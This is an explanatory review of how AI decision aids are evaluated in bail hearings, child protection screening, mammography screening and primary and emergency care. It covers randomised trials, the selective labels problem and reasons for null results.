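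The choice of cases affects the results. Researchers usually pick difficult cases with a definite answer, but many patients in general practice have minor complaints that go away without a diagnosis. An AI that suggests rare diseases may score well on the difficult cases but needlessly alarm patients with minor complaints. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

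Mistakes on written cases also have no real consequences. A doctor who adds an unnecessary biopsy to an answer may lose no points, but in practice a patient would bear the pain and risk, and the hospital would pay for the procedure. Participants have an hour, no other patients waiting and no legal responsibility for the outcome. They also rarely use the AI for long enough to learn its weaknesses or to stop checking its answers. Because the cases describe past or invented patients, even a large gain in scores cannot show whether anyone's health would improve.

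## A randomised trial in court, where some outcomes are never seen

Court records show what real people did after real decisions, which trials on written cases cannot, but those decisions also determine which outcomes can be seen. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail, a deposit paid before release. If the judge accepts a promise, the court later learns whether the person missed a hearing or was arrested again. If the judge sets bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a promise alone, so the record can't show whether bail prevented a crime or kept a harmless person in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Banks have it too, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid their loans.

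Nobody can therefore calculate how often the judge is right, or how often an algorithm would be. Scoring only the people who were released doesn't help, because a judge who releases the 50 safest of 1,000 people may have a nearly perfect record while jailing hundreds needlessly. Researchers also can't safely use released people with similar criminal records to estimate how jailed people would have behaved, because the judge has other information, such as the police account of the arrest or whether the person has a job and family nearby.

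### Showing advice in randomly chosen cases

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set out a way to measure the effect of advice even when some outcomes are never seen. A computer produces a recommendation for every case, but the judge sees it only in randomly chosen cases. The researchers score each decision by what the defendant would do if released on a promise to return to court. Release is wrong if the defendant would then commit a new crime, and bail is unnecessary if the defendant would not.

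The method needs four conditions:

- Chance decides in which cases the judge sees the advice.
- Every case could have fallen into either group.
- The advice affects what people do after the hearing only through the judge's decision.
- Showing the advice in one case does not change decisions in others.

The researchers do not have to know everything the judge knew. They can also study cases that are not near a threshold, which the study of Wikipedia's flags could not do.

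The third condition would fail if the judge told people their score and this changed how they behaved. It could also fail because judges can attach other requirements to a release, such as drug tests or monitoring, which the analysis leaves out. If a high score led the judge to add monitoring, the release would not be the same treatment as one without it.

### Why the missing outcomes cancel out

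Let *B* be the share of people who get bail, *W* the share wrongly released, and *r* the share who would commit a new crime if everyone were released on a promise. The court's records give *B* and *W*, but nobody knows *r*. Of the people who would commit a crime, the judge released *W*, so the rest, *r* − *W*, must be among those with bail. It follows that

- unnecessary bail = *B* − (*r* − *W*) = *B* + *W* − *r*
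- all errors = *W* + (*B* + *W* − *r*) = *B* + 2*W* − *r*

Chance decides who is in each group, so *r* is the same in both, apart from random variation. When researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's, *r* disappears:

change in errors = change in *B* + 2 × change in *W*

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without a score and 1,000 with one. The table shows the errors for two guesses at the unknown number of people who would commit a crime if released.

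| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | 250 | 240 |
| Release | 750 | 760 |
| Release followed by a new crime | 150 | 130 |
| **If 200 in 1,000 would commit a crime** | | |
| Unnecessary bail | 200 | 170 |
| All errors | 350 | 300 |
| **If 300 in 1,000 would commit a crime** | | |
| Unnecessary bail | 100 | 70 |
| All errors | 250 | 200 |

The score prevents 50 errors under either guess, which matches the formula: −10 + 2 × (−20) = −50. The judge's accuracy without the score remains very uncertain. At least 150 people in 1,000 would commit a crime if released, because that many did in the first group. At most 370 would, because 630 people in the second group were released and did not. The judge's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 40%.

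If one unnecessary bail does *c* times the harm of one wrong release, *r* still cancels:

change in harm = (1 + *c*) × change in *W* + *c* × change in *B*

### Why the algorithm alone can only be bounded

The algorithm doesn't decide any defendant's case on its own, so researchers have to work out how it would have done from cases that the judge decided. When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison between them. When the judge releases someone for whom the algorithm recommends bail, the outcome shows which was right. But when the judge sets bail for someone the algorithm would release, researchers can't see what that person would have done if released, so they can't tell which was right.

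Suppose that, in the group without the score, the judge released 200 people for whom the algorithm recommended bail, and 60 of them committed a crime. The algorithm was right about those 60 and wrong about the other 140, so it made 80 more errors than the judge. Suppose also that the judge set bail for 90 people the algorithm would have released. If all 90 would have committed a crime, the algorithm made 90 more errors than the judge on these cases. If none would have, it made 90 fewer. Across both groups, the algorithm could have made anywhere from 10 fewer errors than the judge to 170 more.

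The second group narrows this range. Suppose the algorithm would release 640 people in each group. Without the score, the judge released 550 of them and set bail for the other 90. Of the 550 released, 90 committed a crime. With the score, the judge released 570, and 485 of those committed no crime. Since the groups are alike, at most 640 − 485 = 155 of the 640 in the first group would commit a crime if released. Ninety of them are among those the judge released, so at most 65 are among the 90 given bail. The algorithm makes at most 65 more errors on those 90 people and avoids at least 25, so its overall result lies between 10 fewer errors and 120 more.

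Researchers can calculate such a range for any algorithm that can give an answer in every case, including one built after the trial.

### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. In slides about the study, Imai (2025) reports that more than 25 states use this risk score. It assigns points based on age and criminal history, and doesn't use race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violent crime. A 20-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence, with another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, gets six points for the risk of a new crime, which converts to a rating of 4. The county's rules recommend cash bail if either rating is above 4 or the violence flag is on, so they would recommend releasing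 this person.

To assign cases at random, a clerk numbered them in order, and staff gave the judge the score if the number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to a county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), the county planned to show the score in every eligible case from January 2020. The county did not hear the trial's final results until January 2024.

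The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases.

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases, score recommends release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge releases, score recommends bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge sets bail, score recommends release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Judge sets bail, score recommends bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

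The judge paid some attention to the score. The judge's decisions agreed with its recommendations 69.9% of the time without the score and 75.5% with it, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. But the judge became more lenient with some people and stricter with others, so the share with bail barely changed (25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it).

To see whether these changes improved decisions, the researchers looked at new crimes, which about a quarter of the people committed. The intervals below are calculated from the estimates and standard errors in Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*.

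| | Effect of showing the score (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong releases | +1.8 | −1.8 to 5.4 |
| Unnecessary bail | +2.4 | −1.9 to 6.7 |
| All errors | +4.2 | −2.8 to 11.2 |

All three estimates point towards more errors with the score, but none is statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the error rate is "unchanged" and call the estimates relatively precise, but this overstates the precision of an interval 14 points wide. A reduction of more than about three errors per 100 decisions is unlikely, so the trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but it is much weaker evidence that the score did no harm.

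The method adds to the uncertainty. The share of defendants with bail hardly changed, so the change in errors is roughly twice the change in wrong releases, and doubling an estimate also doubles its margin of error.

In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also evaluated decisions by whether people missed court or committed a violent crime. The score made no significant difference to errors on either outcome.

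### Results by race and gender

Agreement with the score rose by 7.9 points for white people and 3.0 for non-white people, and by 6.5 points for men and 2.5 for women. Only the increases for white people and for men were significant. The 4.9-point gap between the increases for white and non-white people has a standard error of about 4, so it doesn't show that the judge used the score differently by race. The score had no significant effect on errors in any of the four groups, though the evidence is weakest for women, who made up only 21% of the cases.

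Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis of the trial found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men at high risk. That analysis divided people by how they would behave under both lenient and strict decisions, which requires stronger assumptions about what the judge knew. The 2025 method avoids those assumptions but answers a narrower question.

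### The score and a language model deciding alone

The table gives bounds on the difference between the score's decisions and the judge's, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the score does worse. Most of these bounds come from Shin's page, and the upper bounds for all errors are sums of the other two columns.

| Score alone compared with | Wrong releases | Unnecessary bail | All errors |
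|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | −4.0 to 2.0 | 6.7 to 12.7 | 2.7 to 14.7 |
| Judge with the score | −5.8 to 0.2 | 4.2 to 10.2 | −1.6 to 10.4 |

These ranges reflect only the missing outcomes, and chance adds further uncertainty. The clearest result is that following the score alone would lead to more unnecessary bail. It recommended bail for about 36% of people, while the judge set it for about 25%. The data cannot show whether the extra strictness would have prevented some wrong releases.

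Whether the judge or the score is better therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For new crimes, the judge alone is significantly better than the score alone only if one unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one wrong release. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge is preferable when the two errors are about equally bad, which is a stronger claim than their threshold supports. But they found no weighting at which the data clearly favoured the score, even when a wrong release counted as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary bail. Among non-white people, the score alone made significantly more errors in total than the judge. Among white people and women, the comparison was inconclusive at every weighting.

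The researchers also gave the language model Llama 3 the facts used to calculate the score and asked it to decide each case as a Dane County judge. It was harsher than the judge and would have set unnecessary bail more often in every group they examined. Its rate of wrong releases generally did not differ significantly from the judge's. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 is an old model, the researchers report only one prompt, and the model was given neither the police account of the arrest nor anything the defence lawyer said.

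### When to show the score

If the score helps in some cases and harms in others, a court could show it only where it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule of the form "show the score if the risk is high enough". The rule they found showed the score only for people with the violence flag and fairly high ratings on the other two risks. It reduced errors by 1.0 percentage point compared with never showing the score. They concluded that the score is useful only in extreme cases.

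The longer version of the paper gives reason to doubt this. The best rule of the opposite kind, which shows the score only when the risk is low enough, reduced errors by 0.9 points, almost as much. When the researchers judged decisions by missed court dates, showing the score in low-risk cases reduced errors by 3.2 points, and showing it in high-risk cases reduced them by only 0.1. The researchers also chose and tested each rule on the same cases, which tends to exaggerate the gain. A court would need new data before adopting either rule.

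### Judges, outcomes and interim data

All 1,891 cases come from one county, and the analysis treats the judge as a single decision-maker. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, court commissioners made the decisions and did not have to follow the score. More cases from the same officials would not show how other judges use the score.

Spillover between cases could also distort the results. An official who sees the score in half of all cases may learn which facts raise it and apply the same reasoning in the other half. The two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the score's effect, whether good or bad. To make spillover less likely, the researchers used only each person's first arrest in the study, so a score shown at someone's first hearing could not influence their second. Officials could still apply what they learned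 from one person's score to another person's case, although the researchers cite an earlier check that found no sign of spillover. Assigning whole weeks or courtrooms to use the score would reduce this risk but leave fewer independent units to compare.

The choice of outcome also affects the result. Courts learn of new crimes mostly through arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. When violent crime is the only outcome counted, nearly all bail looks unnecessary because violent crime occurs in only about 5% of cases, so whoever sets more bail is almost certain to look worse. This helps explain why, for violent crime, the judge does better than the score even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release.

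Scoring decisions by what people would do if released on a promise also doesn't account for whether bail prevents crime. The method counts bail as the right decision even for people who pay it, go free and commit a crime anyway. Separating them from people whom bail would stop from committing one requires the stronger assumptions of the 2020 analysis.

Finally, these are interim results. Shin warns that the data are meant to illustrate the method, not to support conclusions about the score. The 2025 paper repeats this warning in its results section, but its abstract states the findings without the warning. A court deciding whether to use the score should start with the final report on the whole trial, which Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) submitted to the county in January 2024.

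### Child protection screening

A field experiment in child protection had a more encouraging result. In *Better Together?* (2025), child protection workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a randomised trial (N = 4,681) gave some of them access to an algorithm's predictions. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. It also reduced investigations and other monitoring of Black children. Workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, without simply following the predictions.

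Unlike some outcomes in court, the main outcome here can be seen whatever the decision, because a hospital admits an injured child whether or not anyone investigated the family. Researchers can therefore compare injuries across all the children in each group. The court trial allows a similar comparison of everyone's behaviour, and Imai and colleagues found little overall effect. Comparing total harm shows directly whether people are better off, but not which individual decisions were right. Injuries could fall simply because workers investigated more families, so researchers also need to count the investigations. Serious injuries are probably uncommon, which would make the 21% a rough figure.

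The two tools may have differed in how much new information they gave people. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to information that complemented its predictions. The bail score, by contrast, condensed a criminal record into a few numbers, and the judge may already have known most of that record. This explanation is plausible, but neither trial tested it, and the trials also differed in their tools, decisions and staff.

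*Better Together?* also estimates that workers with the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone, which would be synergy. That estimate is less certain than the finding that injuries fell, because no group of families had its cases decided by the algorithm alone.

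## Trials and records from working clinics

Trials in clinics can use the same kind of outcome as the child protection trial, because patients who get worse usually seek care again whatever the first clinician decided. A trial in daily care can therefore test whether AI makes patients healthier. But clinicians can ignore the AI, and may do so most often when they are busiest. Bad outcomes are also rare in primary care, because most patients recover even after a poor decision.

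Suppose 2% of patients have a bad outcome. A trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 1%, and about 73,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a drop to 1.8%.

### Randomising patients, clinicians or sites

Researchers can randomly assign individual patients, clinicians or whole sites to have the AI's help. Assigning individual patients gives the most precise result for a given number of patients. However, clinicians can then use what they learn from the AI when treating patients in the group without it. Clinical researchers call this contamination, and it usually makes the AI's effect look smaller than it is.

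Assigning clinicians reduces the problem, although colleagues may still pass on what they learn. It also costs precision, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. To make up for this, researchers multiply the number of patients by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians

If each clinician treats 90 patients and differences between clinicians account for just 0.56% of the variation in outcomes, the design effect is 1.5. A trial with 9,000 patients then provides as much information as 6,000 patients with independent outcomes would.

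Assigning whole sites limits contamination further, because staff at different sites rarely work together. But few trials can include many sites, and sites differ in their patients, staff and equipment. With only one site in each group, researchers cannot separate the AI's effect from those differences.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported mammography screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, the AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

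Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening finds nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (calculated) | About 338 | About 262 |
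| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main analysis tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning no more than 20% worse than standard screening. Its rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that interval cancers fell, and Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is too strong. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

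The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Because women were randomly assigned, about the same number in each group should have had cancer, so most of the additional cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years under standard screening. Some would have been found at the next screening, so the AI helped radiologists find them earlier. Others might never have caused any harm. All of them raise measured sensitivity, so only longer follow-up can show how much the women benefited.

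The trial also tested a new workflow in which the AI decided how many radiologists would read each scan and then showed them its marks. The gain could have come from the marks, from radiologists concentrating on the riskiest scans, or from both. To separate these effects, researchers would need two more groups, one in which the AI only sorts the scans and one in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's marks. No group relied on the AI alone, so the trial cannot test for synergy. But MASAI makes the right comparison for a health service choosing between the two workflows, and it provides strong evidence that the AI workflow can replace the standard one with much less reading.

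### A safety check in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about four years and are not medical doctors. In early 2024, Penda added a button to its medical records system that let clinicians ask a language model for feedback on a visit. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 258,106 visits. Clinicians used the button in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later. They rated 31% of the model's answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But they often didn't use the button when a case looked familiar, so an overconfident clinician might never ask for help with the cases they were getting wrong.

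The next version, AI Consult, checked every visit automatically. Whenever a clinician finished a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model GPT-4o reviewed the notes. A green mark meant it had found no concern, and a yellow mark offered advice that the clinician could choose to open. A red mark opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could still keep their decision.

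Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 40,000 visits across the two groups. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the AI. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda.

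| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the later period's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49% of visits, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

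Much of the difference between the two periods probably arose because more clinicians began acting on the warnings. AI Consult also ran silently for the comparison group, so the researchers could measure the share of visits in each group that ended with an unresolved red warning. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were doing little about them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The later reductions therefore reflect the tool and the campaign together. Some of the coaching might have improved care by itself, for example by getting clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards.

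The ratings have two weaknesses. Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), and random disagreement makes a real improvement look smaller. But the doctors saw only written records, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some care may have looked better only because clinicians recorded more of it, which would help explain why history-taking improved most. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

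Patients' reported recovery did not clearly differ between the groups. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were no better (p = 0.23), but fewer than 40% of patients answered. Whether patients seek care elsewhere may also be a poor measure of the care they received. Patients who got an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

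### Patient outcomes in the second Penda trial

A second trial measured patients' health more carefully. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and doctors who did not know which group each patient was in decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

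Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%), but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the comparison group's. If patients there tended to do worse for other reasons, the unadjusted comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

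Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They write in their abstract that the AI "did not reduce treatment failure", but the data are also compatible with a useful reduction. They planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only advises. Hospital admissions and deaths were even rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in these outcomes.

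Contamination may also have hidden some benefit. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings, and in the 2025 survey one clinician had already noticed "a ripple effect on non users of AI". A software error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Half of Penda's clinicians had also used AI Consult until 18 April 2025, and the new trial began on 22 April. Any of them who joined the comparison group would have retained whatever they had learned from it.

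The trial did find better records in the AI group, where experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate. But it found no clear differences in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or managed high blood pressure, so it is uncertain how far the better records reflect better care. Antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

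Two weeks may also be too short to see the benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who credits AI Consult with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart condition, and the child may need surgery. A trial would miss the benefit of catching such a condition if an undiagnosed infant seemed well for the next 14 days.

### Use over a shift in an emergency department

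Clinicians may also stop using a good tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of Shaked, a system of several language models that gives suggestions to emergency doctors. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of the department, one with Shaked and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled suggestions appropriate. However, patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units, and a 9-minute reduction in the time for specialist consultations was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

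Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 39% after four hours and 14% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible, but the department may also get busier later in a shift. Fatigue within a shift doesn't easily explain why use fell over the four weeks, since doctors start new shifts throughout. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the system helped with. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98), so at least some were choosing when to use it.

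The system's developers describe much larger benefits. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports their claim that Shaked has cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The study gives little support for gains of that size, but because it had only one unit in each group, it is not strong evidence against them either.

### Skill after regular AI use

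AI can also change how well people work without it. At Penda, the share of visits in which the AI's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and stayed at 45–50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. But the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that triggered fewer warnings, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

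A Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) raised the opposite concern. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The researchers examined past records from four centres that had begun using such AI, and counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma when working without it. The rate fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. The doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers quoted in The Hospitalist.

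The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the design cannot show that AI caused it. All the centres introduced AI, so there was no comparison group. Staff may have become busier, or the patients may have changed. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not necessarily for every other difference in risk. Doctors may also have chosen to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate among patients examined without it.

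The researchers were surprised that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher rates. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because a centre whose rate is high in one period partly by luck will tend to have a lower rate in the next, with or without AI. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it would not by itself explain a fall at all four.

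Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Someone used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less carefully when the marks are missing. That would harm patients just as much, but a reminder might fix it, whereas lost skill would take practice to regain. Researchers could test the effect properly by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres first, then comparing unaided examinations at all the centres over the same months.

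Whatever its cause, such a drop would distort other studies. If a hospital tests its doctors without AI after they have used it for a year, they may score lower than they did before they started using it, which would make the AI appear to help more than it does. At Penda, clinicians may have learned from the AI, which would make it appear to help less in the same test.

### Finding the cause of a null result

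When a trial finds no benefit, clinicians may not have used the AI, its advice may have been poor, or they may have used good advice badly. To tell these apart, researchers need to record every step for the same visits. Suppose that at each of three clinics, clinicians' first plans contain 1,000 serious errors in 5,000 visits:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in first plans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
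| AI gives the right warning | 900 | 250 | 900 |
| Clinician reads the warning | 225 | 225 | 810 |
| Clinician corrects the error | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The AI leads to 200 corrections at each clinic, but the clinics need different remedies. Clinic A needs to get its clinicians to read the warnings. The review *Bridging the Gap* gives an extreme example from a Canadian emergency department, where staff had to print the AI's output and hand it to doctors, and did not always do so. Clinic B needs a better AI. Clinic C needs to find out why its clinicians don't act on good warnings they have read. Each clinic should also count the cases in which wrong advice turned a good plan into a bad one, since these cancel out some of the corrections.

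A problem like Clinic B's appeared in the trial of Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic tool, in which 82 doctors diagnosed written cases faster with the tool but no more accurately. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the tool alone put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases. Doctors who used it also scored 33.3%, so following it more closely could hardly have helped. Doctors with their usual resources scored 35.0%. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) adds that before consulting anything, the tool group had scored 22.2% and the comparison group 23.3%. Without the comparison group, the tool would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 points.

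The second Penda trial looks more like Clinic C. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Full acceptances and refusals total 427, so at least 289 of the 716 responses not considered justified were partial. Clinicians often acted on a warning but, in the experts' view, did not do enough. But the experts had read the AI's advice, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it. The review also covered only red warnings, so it could not count the errors that the AI missed.

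The 12 patient safety reports from the 2025 study show how to sort individual cases:

| What happened | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gave a useful warning that the clinician did not see or follow | 3 | 3 (hidden by design) |
| The AI failed to suggest a safer alternative | 3 | 0 |
| The AI could not have helped, for example because the notes lacked key details | 1 | 2 |

In each group, one patient died after the AI system had generated useful warnings. The clinician in the comparison group could not have seen them. In the AI group, the researchers could not tell whether the clinician had ignored the warnings or never seen them, because the system did not yet record acknowledgements. It is therefore unclear whether the clinic needed a more reliable display or more persuasive advice.

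Running the AI silently for the comparison group also helps to measure reliance. Clinicians in that group resolved many problems without seeing a warning, so researchers should not credit the AI with every warning that clinicians in the other group resolved. But the share of unresolved warnings is useful only if the warnings are right. For diagnosis, the doctors on the panel found errors in 46% of visits that ended in red and 21% of those that ended in green. For the choice of tests, the figures were 29% and 31%, so the colour did not indicate whether clinicians had made an error. Pressing clinicians to clear warnings about tests would waste their time and could lead them to order tests that patients don't need.

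Researchers should log use, but they should not simply compare visits in which clinicians used the AI with visits in which they did not. Clinicians may open it for their hardest cases, which would make it look harmful. The safer comparison is between everyone assigned to have the AI and everyone assigned to work without it. If access affects patients only when clinicians use the tool, then

average effect of access = share of visits with use × average effect in those visits

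If a tool saves 20 minutes per visit when doctors open it, and they open it in half of visits, the average saving across all visits is 10 minutes. In a randomised trial, researchers can estimate the benefit in visits where doctors used the tool by dividing the average effect by the share of visits in which they used it.

A trial may find no benefit even though clinicians corrected many errors. If 5% of uncorrected errors lead to treatment failure within two weeks, the 200 corrections prevent 10 failures in 5,000 visits at each of the three clinics, or two per 1,000 visits. The second Penda trial, with more than 9,000 patients, was too small to detect a difference of that size.
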